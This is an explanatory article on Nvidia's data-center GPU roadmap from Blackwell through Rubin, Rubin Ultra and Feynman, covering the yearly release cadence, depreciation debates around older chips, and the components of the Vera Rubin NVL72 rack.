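# Nvidia's Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman roadmap and its yearly release cadence

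## What has Nvidia announced to follow Blackwell?

Nvidia is an American company that designs data center processors, and its chips do more of the world's AI computing than any other company's. It names each generation after a scientist. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. Vera Rubin followed in 2026, and Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. The company publishes this roadmap and revises it at trade shows. Buyers need it because a data center takes years to plan, and the racks of 2028 may need different power and cooling from those of 2026. Forecasters use it to estimate how much computing AI developers will have by the end of the decade.

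### What a data-center GPU does

Engineers first built graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games. Drawing a frame means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once, and running a neural network is much the same kind of work. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. The numbers the model has learned are its parameters, or weights, and the largest models have a trillion or more.

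During training, GPUs run text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the GPU reads the user's prompt, and in decode, it writes the answer one token at a time.

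How fast a GPU runs a model depends on how many multiplications it can do each second, how quickly it can read from memory, and how quickly it can exchange results with other GPUs. A hypothetical example shows how the first two differ. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, so the weights fill 50 gigabytes, and the GPU does 10 petaflops (10 million billion operations a second) and reads 10 terabytes a second from memory. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion in all. The arithmetic takes 20 microseconds, while reading the weights takes 5 milliseconds, 250 times as long. In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to read the weights again for every token, and faster arithmetic would hardly help. In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the GPU can read the weights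 once and apply them to every token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the reading still takes 5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 200 milliseconds.

Operators make decode more efficient by serving many users in a batch, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user. However, each user's answer comes more slowly as the batch grows. The GPU also has to store and read the key-value cache, a running record of every conversation. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a March 2026 keynote, chief executive Jensen Huang tells customers that high total output and quick answers are "enemies of each other", because the first needs a lot of arithmetic, the second needs a lot of memory bandwidth, and a chip has limited area to divide between them.

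Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one GPU. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, according to Huang in the same keynote, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Developers therefore split such a model across several GPUs, which have to exchange partial results for every token. Training adds more traffic because many groups of GPUs process different text and must add up their corrections after each step to keep every copy of the model the same. A GPU that has finished its share often has to wait for the others' results.

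### From the die to the rack

The lithography machines that print circuits cannot make a die, a single piece of silicon, much larger than 800 square millimeters, a ceiling called the reticle limit. Nvidia builds a bigger processor by placing two dies side by side in one package, with connections fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single GPU. The package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of memory dies piled on top of each other with thousands of connections to the GPU. Blackwell uses HBM3E, and Rubin uses the next version, HBM4.

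Packages go into a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person. Nvidia's current rack design is code-named Oberon. Its Vera Rubin version contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software and keep the GPUs supplied with work. NVLink, Nvidia's own link, connects all 72 GPUs so that they can work as one machine. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, reprinted in Signal Integrity Journal, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or about 260 for the rack. Nvidia says mixture-of-experts models require this speed. These models send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, which can be on different GPUs, so tokens constantly move between GPUs.

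Engineers call this tight joining scale-up. Connecting racks over slower, longer-range networks is called scale-out, and NVIDIA offers both InfiniBand and Ethernet for it. The company also sells Rubin in smaller units of eight or four GPUs. The eight-GPU board can use conventional x86 processors instead of Vera CPUs.

Performance figures for all these products depend on the number format and on whether the chip can skip zeros. Nvidia gives its highest figures in NVFP4, which stores a number in 4 bits. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, so each group of sixteen numbers shares a scaling factor that recovers some of the lost range. Short numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can multiply more of them each second, at some risk to accuracy. Sparse figures apply when half the weights, in a fixed pattern, are zero and the chip skips them. They can be double the dense figures,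 which count every multiplication. Nvidia rated its fastest first-generation Blackwell GPU at 20 petaflops sparse in 4-bit arithmetic, or 10 dense. Most models do not have their zeros in the required pattern, so dense figures are the safer basis for comparison.

### How the roadmap took shape

Huang first named Rubin in June 2024 at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, less than three months after launching Blackwell. His slide showed Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin with a new CPU called Vera for 2026, and Rubin Ultra for 2027. It included little beyond names, years and the type of memory.

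Nvidia gave specifications for Blackwell's successors in March 2025 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. According to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap for the next three years*, Huang said the Vera Rubin NVL144 rack would ship in the second half of 2026. It would deliver 3.6 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and run three times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra rack due in 2025. Huang also showed Rubin Ultra, with four GPU dies in a package, and a denser rack called Kyber to hold it. Nvidia scheduled Feynman for 2028 and described its memory only as "next-gen HBM".

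In January 2026, Nvidia presented Rubin as a platform of six chips at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show. The chips are a GPU, a CPU, an NVLink switch, an Ethernet switch, a network adapter and a processor that handles storage and security. Nvidia said the platform was in full production and that products from partners would be available in the second half of the year.

Nvidia presented the latest full version of its roadmap at GTC in March 2026. The company added a seventh chip to Vera Rubin, an inference processor built on technology licensed from the startup Groq. Huang said the Rubin Ultra chip was "taping out", meaning its finished design was going to the factory. He also described two ways to connect large numbers of GPUs. Kyber would connect 144 over copper, while customers who kept the Oberon rack could connect 576 over optical links.

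Nvidia also gave more details about Feynman at that conference. Jon Peddie Research reported that it would stack GPU dies on top of each other, a first for Nvidia, and use custom HBM and a new manufacturing process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. NVIDIA (2026) named the accompanying CPU Rosa, after the crystallographer Rosalind Franklin, and said the system would use Kyber racks with both copper and optical connections.

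Nvidia's roadmap has a new product every year but a new GPU architecture only every second year, because Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra are enlarged or improved versions of the generation before them. Huang's closing line in this part of the keynote, "Every single year, brand new architecture," was imprecise.

### Why NVL144 became NVL72

The number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs that NVLink joins, but Nvidia has changed how it counts them. For Blackwell it counted packages, so a rack with 72 packages was an NVL72. In March 2025 it switched to counting dies, so it called the planned Vera Rubin rack, which also had 72 packages but with two dies in each, "Vera Rubin NVL144". By January 2026 Nvidia was counting packages again and called the same rack "Vera Rubin NVL72".

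The performance figures support the conclusion that the Vera Rubin NVL144 rack has 72 GPU packages, the same number as the Blackwell Ultra NVL72. In 2025, Nvidia rated the NVL144 at 3.6 exaflops. In 2026, it rated each Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops for inference, and 72 times 50 petaflops is 3.6 exaflops. Anyone who compared the two racks' names in 2025 could easily have concluded that the new one held twice as many packages.

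The Kyber names are even more confusing because Nvidia has reused old names with new meanings. In 2025 it called the Kyber rack NVL576, counting four dies in each of 144 packages. Nvidia now counts packages, so the rack is called "Kyber NVL144". It has twice as many packages as the rack labelled NVL144 a year earlier. NVL576 now refers to eight Oberon racks of 72 packages each, connected by optical links. The NVL1152 that Jon Peddie Research lists for Feynman is likewise eight times 144.

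Counting packages also has a drawback, because the name stays the same even if Nvidia puts less silicon in each package. A Kyber NVL144 with four-die packages would contain 576 GPU dies, and one with two-die packages would contain 288. Whether Rubin Ultra will use four-die or two-die packages is now an open question.

### The roadmap in December 2026

| Generation | First announced | Promised year | GPU dies per package | Memory | CPU | Rack | Status |
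|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 2024 | 2 | HBM3E | Grace | Oberon NVL72 | On the market |
| Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | 2025 | 2 | HBM3E | Grace | Oberon NVL72 | On the market |
| Vera Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | 2 | HBM4 | Vera | Oberon NVL72 | Shipping in volume |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | 2027 | **Disputed:** 4 in the 2025 plan, 2 in reports of 2026 | HBM4E | Vera | Oberon NVL72; Kyber NVL144 (**disputed:** 2027 or 2028) | In development |
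| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 | Number not public; stacked dies | Custom HBM | Rosa | Kyber | In development |

NVIDIA reported in its results of November 17, 2026, that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had shipped. Vera Rubin sales came to $20 billion in the first quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). According to Kerravala (*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026), the largest cloud companies brought the racks into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks had needed.

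The disputed roadmap entries all concern Rubin Ultra. At the end of June 2026, Shilov, in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026), relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. This does not necessarily contradict Huang's remark in March about taping out, because a tape-out fixes the design of a die but not the number of dies in a package. Days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because of trouble with the large circuit board that replaces the rack's cables. Nvidia replied only that "Our roadmap is intact," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), and would not tell the magazine whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. In mid-July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did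 not address the Kyber reports, as Shilov noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

Nvidia still gives 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman, according to Kerravala's account of the November earnings call. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said in the results that "our roadmap is on track". These statements do not settle the dispute. Huang had already said in March that Oberon would remain available to customers who did not want to change racks, so Nvidia could deliver a two-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027, bring out Kyber a year later, and still say it had kept to the years on its roadmap.

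## Why does Nvidia release a new data-center GPU every year?

Nvidia used to promise its largest customers a new data-center GPU every two years, though it rarely kept to that interval exactly. The trade publication The Next Platform lists launches of Pascal in April 2016, Volta in May 2017, Ampere in May 2020 and Hopper in March 2022. The gaps were 13, 36 and 22 months.

In October 2023, Nvidia announced a "one-year rhythm" on a slide for investors. According to CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’*, it planned the H200 and the B100 for 2024 and a chip with the placeholder name X100 for 2025. Its InfiniBand and Ethernet products would also move to yearly releases. Huang used the same phrase on an earnings call in May 2024, when he told analysts that another chip would follow Blackwell. King and Savov (2024) reported from Computex a few days later that he planned to upgrade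 the company's AI accelerators every year. According to Nvidia's account of his Computex speech, Huang said the company would design a whole data center, split it into parts that customers can buy, and "push everything to technology limits" each year.

### How much is new each year

The yearly schedule has not shortened the gap between new architectures.

| Architecture | Launch | Months since the previous one | Improved version |
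|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | May 2017 | 13 | V100 with twice the memory, 2018 |
| Ampere | May 2020 | 36 | A100 with twice the memory, 2020 |
| Hopper | March 2022 | 22 | H200, 2024 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 24 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 22 | Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027 |
| Feynman | Planned for 2028 | At least 24 | Not announced |

Nvidia was already releasing improved versions of its architectures before 2023. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence* notes that the company once released GPUs every year, often without a new architecture. Since 2023, Nvidia has given the improved version its own year on the roadmap and has usually done more than add memory. Blackwell Ultra, for example, has 50% more memory and 50% more dense 4-bit throughput than Blackwell.

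Changing only a GPU's memory can make decode much faster. The H200 has the same Hopper processor as the H100, but it reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory instead of 3.35. That 43% gain in bandwidth can speed up decode by up to 43%.

### How Nvidia keeps up the pace

A GPU takes longer than a year to design, so Nvidia has to work on several generations at once to release one every year. In June 2024 it was developing Rubin before Blackwell had shipped in volume, and by March 2026 it was developing Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman at the same time. Working on several generations at once takes a lot of engineers. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to NVIDIA (2026).

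Nvidia also limits how much it changes at once. It said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the Blackwell Ultra system, the GB300, would have the same architecture, footprint, and electrical and mechanical specifications as the GB200. Cloud companies could therefore keep the systems and manufacturing they had set up for the GB200. Rubin, by contrast, has a new GPU but keeps the Oberon rack design.

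The other technique is to design the chips of a rack together. At the Rubin launch in January 2026, Huang credited the company's "annual cadence" and "extreme codesign across six new chips", IT-Online reported. Codesign gives Nvidia more ways to improve its products when transistors are not getting much better. TSMC made Blackwell on a refined version of the process it had used for Hopper, so most of Blackwell's gain had to come from a second die in the package, faster memory, 4-bit arithmetic and an NVLink network of 72 GPUs. But a rack needs all of its chips, so a delay to any one of them can hold up the product.

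These methods make yearly releases possible but don't explain why Nvidia chooses that schedule, since a company could use the same methods to make a larger improvement every two years.

### Competition, power and revenue

In 2023, outside analysts mostly attributed the new schedule to competition. Patel and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition*, presented it in the context of Google's "unprecedented" plan to build out its own AI infrastructure with TPUs, the AI chips it designs. The Next Platform saw the H200 as a stopgap against AMD's MI300X, a GPU that would have more memory and bandwidth than the H100. It also suggested that the roadmap could be a way to cover for Blackwell being late.

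The dates are consistent with Nvidia responding to the MI300X, which AMD launched in December 2023, but not with Nvidia copying AMD's yearly schedule. AMD announced that schedule in June 2024, eight months after Nvidia's slide and a day after Huang's Computex speech. It planned the MI325X for 2024, the MI350 for 2025 and the MI400 for 2026. The MI325X was a memory upgrade, much like Nvidia's H200.

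Companies that design chips for their own data centers have moved at a similar pace. Google announced new TPUs in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Amazon made its Trainium2 chip generally available in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Whatever Nvidia's original motive, it would now struggle to return to a two-year cycle, because its chips would face newer rivals for half of each cycle. Google and Amazon also buy Nvidia's GPUs in large numbers, and a roadmap with release dates gives them a reason to keep including those GPUs in their plans.

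However, as The Next Platform pointed out, cadence matters less than volume when customers want three to five times what a company can deliver. In 2023 they were buying almost any chip that could multiply matrices, including an Intel line with no future. Supply is still short, and Colette Kress said in August 2026 that it should remain a constraint until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Nvidia is therefore unlikely to lose this quarter's sales to a rival. If competition drives the schedule, it must be competition for orders in later years.

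Huang usually argues that because a data center has a fixed supply of electricity, its owner can earn more only by getting more tokens from each watt. "Now, compute is revenue," he said in Nvidia's August results. This is an argument for better chips, but the case for releasing them every year depends on when customers build data centers.

Suppose output per watt doubles every two years. If Nvidia released a chip only every second year, a customer whose building was finished in the off year would have to fill it with a year-old design. If Nvidia instead released a chip every year, each about 41% more efficient than the last, that customer would get about 41% more output from the same power for as long as the machines stayed in place. The four largest buyers plan to spend about $670 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*), so some large site is always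 nearly ready for its GPUs. The benefit depends on the in-between chip being substantially more efficient, which Nvidia's headline claims don't establish. Its promise of "up to" ten times lower cost per token for Rubin is a best case, and it compares two architectures.

Nvidia also has a financial reason. While supply is short, it can't raise revenue much by finding more buyers, but it can earn more from each wafer and memory stack it obtains. A new generation is a natural occasion to set a new price. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026, up from 72.4% a year before. It slipped only to 74.8% in the next quarter, when Vera Rubin sales began in earnest. Nvidia can also raise prices at other times. In November Shilov reported that rising costs had led it to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

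The engineering is also becoming easier for Nvidia to afford. Research and development spending fell as a share of revenue, from 9% in the quarter to July 2025 to 7% a year later, because sales grew faster than the budget. A rival matching the schedule would have to spread similar costs over far fewer chips.

Nvidia keeps selling older generations after it launches a new one. Vera Rubin's first $20 billion made up less than a fifth of that quarter's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, and Nvidia was still shipping Hopper parts in 2026. Because it can sell three architectures at once, a yearly launch is less disruptive than it sounds.

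Of these explanations, competition best explains why Nvidia changed its schedule when it did. At the time, customers were short of chips more than of power, and AMD was about to offer more memory. Power and revenue better explain why the schedule has lasted.

### What yearly releases cost the buyer

Anyone who buys a rack knows that Nvidia plans to sell a better one a year later. Investors disagree about how this affects the older rack's value, and their argument has centered on depreciation. A company that buys a rack spreads the expense over the years it expects to use it, known as the rack's useful life.

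A hypothetical rack costs $4 million and will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life. Depreciation is $1.33 million a year over three years, or $667,000 a year over six. If the rack brings in $1.5 million a year after running costs, the company reports a yearly profit of $167,000 on the three-year schedule and $833,000 on the six-year one, although it receives the same cash. The longer schedule is riskier because a company that scraps the rack after three years must write off the $2 million still on its books.

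Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were doing this, and called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. His reasoning, as Duprey summarizes it, is that if Nvidia releases a new product every 12 to 18 months, each generation has a shorter economic life than the companies assume in their accounts, so they overstate today's profits at the expense of later years. Huang had given this view some support in March 2025, when he joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hopper chips away.

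Companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. Microsoft and Alphabet have raised their estimates for certain servers to between four and six years. In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years the same month.

GPUs do not seem to wear out in three years. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an American research cluster, where operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates are rough because only six cards were replaced, but they are far lower than a three-year lifespan would produce. Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launching them by Zeoli's account, and Microsoft's Azure kept the V100 for eight years. These figures measure how long each model was offered, so many of the individual cards will have been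 younger.

Rental prices for old chips are better evidence. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By Zeoli's figures, the spot price fell to $4.77 in mid-2024 and $3.60 in early 2025, and one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, the month before Burry published his estimate. Prices then rose, with one-year contracts at $2.35 by March 2026 and the spot price at $2.75 in mid-September. Carmen Li, who runs the price tracker Silicon Data, has also said that rents for some older chips rose as newer generations arrived.

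This weakens the simplest form of Burry's argument, that each new generation makes the last one nearly worthless, but doesn't fully rebut it. Even after the recovery, the spot price of an H100 was 42% lower than in mid-2024. The A100's rental price has fallen more steadily, from $4.10 an hour when Amazon began renting it out in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later. An A100 costs only about 40 cents an hour to run, so its owner still has good reason to keep it on. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

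Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable useful life for a GPU, but that it's a mistake to charge the same depreciation every year. His example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At actual rents, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the last three years, it will have earned half of its six-year total of $101,000 in the first two. Equal depreciation of $6,667 a year would be 21% of its earnings after running costs in year one and 56% in year six.

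Across a whole fleet, rapid growth hides the effect because most of the chips are young. In his model, depreciation takes 31% of net cash when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Profit margins would fall by about nine points even if no chips failed and accounting policy stayed the same. The H100's first owners earned unusually high rents in 2023, though, so a Rubin bought today may have earnings spread more evenly over its life.

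In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Shivaram Rajgopal objects to the replies for a different reason. He argues that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off. A chip can be economically obsolete while still running, because a competitor with newer machines can do the same work for less.

New GPUs would have to produce tokens much more cheaply than an H100 before its owner would do better to switch it off. An H100 rented at $2.75 an hour has running costs of 40 cents an hour. If new GPUs were plentiful and could produce tokens for a quarter of what they cost on that H100, its rent would have to fall to about 69 cents an hour to compete, which would still cover its running costs. If the new GPUs were ten times cheaper, the rent would have to fall to about 28 cents, less than the H100 costs to run.

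New GPUs are currently scarce, so customers rent old ones at prices they would be unlikely to pay in a well-supplied market. Kress said in August that Nvidia's compute was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", which is strong evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence of how long a GPU stays useful. A rack installed at the end of 2026 and depreciated over six years has to keep earning money until the end of 2032, almost five years after the period in which she expected supply to be tight.

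Nvidia's argument about power is also in tension with its assurances about old chips. If electricity were the only limit, owners would remove their A100s and use the power for Rubin. They often can't, because new racks may need new buildings, power equipment and cooling, as Rajgopal notes. This keeps older GPUs in use for now, but it will be less of an obstacle to replacing them as operators rebuild old sites.

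Lenders have been fairly cautious. Zeoli says that loans secured on GPUs are usually repaid within three to five years, before the customer's contract ends. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders accepted straight-line depreciation over six years, but with no value left at the end. CoreWeave's credit agreements also restrict the sale of GPU servers, so resale prices are only a limited guide to what the machines are worth. Cape Fear Advisors expects a better test when the first contracts expire and operators have to rent the same machines out again.

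## What is inside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack?

The basic unit of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is what Nvidia calls a superchip, which combines two GPUs and one CPU. Each compute tray holds two superchips, and the rack holds 18 compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays. Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in the whole rack, including the memory stacks.

### The Rubin GPU

According to NVIDIA, the two dies of a Rubin GPU have 336 billion transistors and 224 streaming multiprocessors in total. A streaming multiprocessor is a block of circuits with its own small memory and arithmetic units, and the GPU gets its speed from running all 224 at once. Each multiprocessor has four Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results.

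A GPU calculates each number in the output of a matrix multiplication by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, pair by pair, and adding up the products. A Rubin Tensor Core handles twice as many pairs per clock cycle as a Blackwell one. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 petaflops in dense 4-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times as much as Blackwell. The doubling per core explains part of that increase, and the rest must come from having more Tensor Cores, running them faster, or both.

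The dies share 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second. Until October 2026, Nvidia had promised 22. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), the company then said that its earlier specifications had been preliminary targets and that the new ones were what the system could sustain in volume production. The rack's memory capacity and arithmetic ratings stayed the same. The cut was larger for the eight-GPU board, whose memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes a second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

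Nvidia counts Rubin as a new architecture, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes the change from Blackwell as relatively small. Engineers had to rewrite their kernels, the small programs a GPU executes, when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, though engineers will still need to tune them to get the best performance.

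One new feature that needs new software stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Every 512 weights share a table, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,094, so its weights would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. Decode would also be faster because the GPUs would read less data for each token. Whether the answers would be as good depends on how well developers choose the eight values.

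Scientific simulations gain much less from Rubin. Many of them need 64-bit arithmetic, which the GPU runs at 33 teraflops. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that this is slower than Hopper. Nvidia says software can emulate 64-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores at up to 200 teraflops, but HWCooling does not consider that a full replacement.

### Why the inference figure is higher

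Nvidia rates each GPU at 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference, in the same number format. According to the footnotes in its specifications, the training figure is dense and the inference figure is sparse. The inference figure relies on a feature Nvidia calls adaptive compression, which removes some of the numbers while the model runs.

This is easiest to follow in attention, the step in which a model calculates how much each earlier token matters to the one it is processing. The GPU first calculates a score for every earlier token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the GPU uses the weights to average the information it has stored about each token. These steps take a lot of computation in a long conversation.

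Rubin calculates all the scores, then keeps two from each group of four and records which two it kept, so softmax and the averaging step process only half as many numbers. The output has the usual format, so the rest of the model doesn't have to change. Rubin can apply the same method to intermediate values elsewhere in the model.

How much this harms the answer depends on the scores. Suppose a group has scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the GPU keeps the two highest. Softmax weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its score, so the first two have 98% of the group's weight, and dropping the others changes little. If all four scores were equal, dropping two would lose half the weight.

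Earlier Nvidia GPUs, starting with Ampere in 2020, also skipped two values in every four, but only among the model's weights. Developers had to remove half the weights and retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Ibarra and colleagues say this is why nobody used the feature. Rubin instead drops some of the values it has just calculated, so developers can use the feature on a finished model.

In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data, and that discarding half the attention scores was "not obviously free". Nvidia responded to part of this criticism in August at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. It showed benchmark results in which sparse models scored close to dense ones, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It also said most models would need no changes and operators could switch the feature on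 with a flag. The results are Nvidia's own, on benchmarks it selected, so customers will want to test their own models first.

Even where it works well, the feature raises the GPU's rating only from 35 petaflops to 50. Skipping half the multiplications would in theory double the rating to 70, so something else, perhaps power, must limit it. Nvidia's claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference performance compares Rubin's 50 sparse petaflops with Blackwell's 10 dense ones. The ratio is 3.5 if both are dense and 2.5 if both are sparse.

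### The Vera CPU

The CPUs keep the GPUs supplied with work. They also run the programs that AI agents write and the tools the agents use, so a slow CPU can leave expensive GPUs idle.

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself. Its predecessor, Grace, had 72 cores designed by Arm. Nvidia puts all 88 cores on one die and the memory and input-output controllers on separate, smaller dies. Each core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, for a total of 176.

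On most server CPUs that run two threads per core, the threads compete for the same circuits, and one can slow down unpredictably when the other gets busy. Vera instead divides each core between its threads. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* reports that Vera's Olympus core has 18 execution pipes, with eight for whole-number arithmetic and branches, six for vectors and four for reading and writing memory. The pipes come in pairs, which makes the core easy to split. Splitting it makes timing more consistent. NVIDIA says that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, CPU jobs often finish too late for their results to influence the next training step.

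Each Vera can have up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also found in phones and laptops, and can read it at 1.2 terabytes a second. Grace had at most 480 gigabytes and less than half the bandwidth.

A link called NVLink-C2C joins each Vera CPU to its two GPUs at 1.8 terabytes a second, about seven times the bandwidth of the PCIe connection that servers normally use for a GPU. The link is coherent, which means that when one chip changes a value in memory, the hardware stops the others from using an old copy. The CPU and GPUs can therefore share a single set of memory addresses, and a GPU can read data in the CPU's memory directly, without a program copying it across first.

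This is useful for the key-value cache, the GPU's record of each conversation. A user might build up a conversation of 200,000 tokens with a model of 100 billion parameters, then take a break. If the cache takes up 200 kilobytes per token, it fills 40 gigabytes, or 14% of a Rubin GPU's memory. If the operator deleted it, the GPU would have to process the whole conversation again when the user came back. That would take at least 1.1 seconds at the full dense 4-bit rate, during which the GPU could serve nobody else.

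With Vera, the operator can move the cache to the CPU's memory and give the space on the GPU to another user. If one GPU gets half the link, and half of that bandwidth runs in each direction, it can fetch the cache at 450 gigabytes a second, so the conversation is ready again in about 90 milliseconds. But the CPU's memory is poorly suited to data the GPU needs for every token, because a Rubin GPU can read its own memory 16 times as fast as Vera can read its LPDDR5X.

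Nvidia also sells Vera without GPUs. TechSpot notes that Grace was mainly a companion to Nvidia's GPUs, while Nvidia is marketing Vera as a general-purpose data center processor. According to Nvidia, a separate Vera rack holds 256 of the CPUs and can run more than 22,500 sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents can run code safely. That is one sandbox per core, since the 256 CPUs have 22,528 cores in total.

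Nvidia says Vera runs sandboxes up to 50% faster than competing processors. But the CPU market is much more competitive than the GPU market, with Intel, AMD and several designers of Arm chips already in it. ServeTheHome described Nvidia's first results on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of benchmarks, as "not all rosy".

### How NVLink 6 joins the GPUs

The nine switch trays hold 36 NVLink switch chips, and every GPU connects to all of them. Data can therefore go from any GPU to any other through a single switch, so software doesn't have to keep track of which GPUs are neighbors.

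Nvidia launched this sixth generation of NVLink at 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, twice Blackwell's figure, but lowered the rating to 3 in October 2026. That cut the rack's total from 260 to 216 terabytes a second. These ratings count both directions, so each GPU can send 1.5 terabytes a second while receiving the same amount.

GPUs use the bandwidth between them to run mixture-of-experts models, for example. A hypothetical model might have 288 experts in each layer, four on every GPU, and use eight of them for each token. The GPU handling a conversation runs attention and produces a list of 8,192 numbers for the new token. A small network called the router scores the experts and picks eight. The GPU then sends a copy of the list to each GPU that holds a chosen expert. Those GPUs run the chosen experts and send back new lists. The next layer can't start until the first GPU has combined these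 lists into one.

Suppose each GPU serves 256 users, and each number takes one byte to send and two to return. In every layer, a GPU sends about 17 megabytes for its own users and returns about 34 megabytes of results for users on other GPUs. Moving those 50 megabytes at 1.5 terabytes a second takes 34 microseconds. In a model with 60 such layers, communication adds 2 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token.

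Without NVLink, the GPUs would have to use the network between racks, over which each GPU can send about 0.2 terabytes a second. The same traffic would take 15 milliseconds per token. Even if all the arithmetic were instant, no user could get more than about 66 tokens a second. Software can hide some of the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, but not all of it, because each layer needs the results of the one before.

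When a GPU serves only a few users and its messages are small, bandwidth matters less and the delay before each message arrives takes up more of the time. On Blackwell, the sender had to confirm that its data had arrived before setting a flag, which the receiver kept checking. On Rubin, the receiver counts the incoming writes and starts work when it has them all. Ibarra and colleagues consider this change important because Blackwell's NVLink delays were several times as long as those of Google's and Amazon's AI chips.

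Rubin also switches faster between experts on the same GPU. Each expert's weights are at a different place in memory. Blackwell had to update a stored description of that location before loading the weights, whereas Rubin can include the new address in the load instruction.

The switches can also do arithmetic. In training, for example, GPUs have to add up their corrections to the model and then all receive the total. One common method passes partial sums around a ring. With 72 GPUs, each sends almost twice as much data as it started with, once to add everything up and once to share the result. If the switches do the adding, each GPU sends its corrections once and receives the total once. This fits NVIDIA's claim that the feature can reduce network congestion by up to 50% in such operations.

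### Connections to the rest of the data center

Two other kinds of chip connect the rack to the outside. ConnectX-9 is a network adapter that links GPUs in different racks over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Each GPU has two 800-gigabit links (*Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026), which together carry 0.2 terabytes a second.

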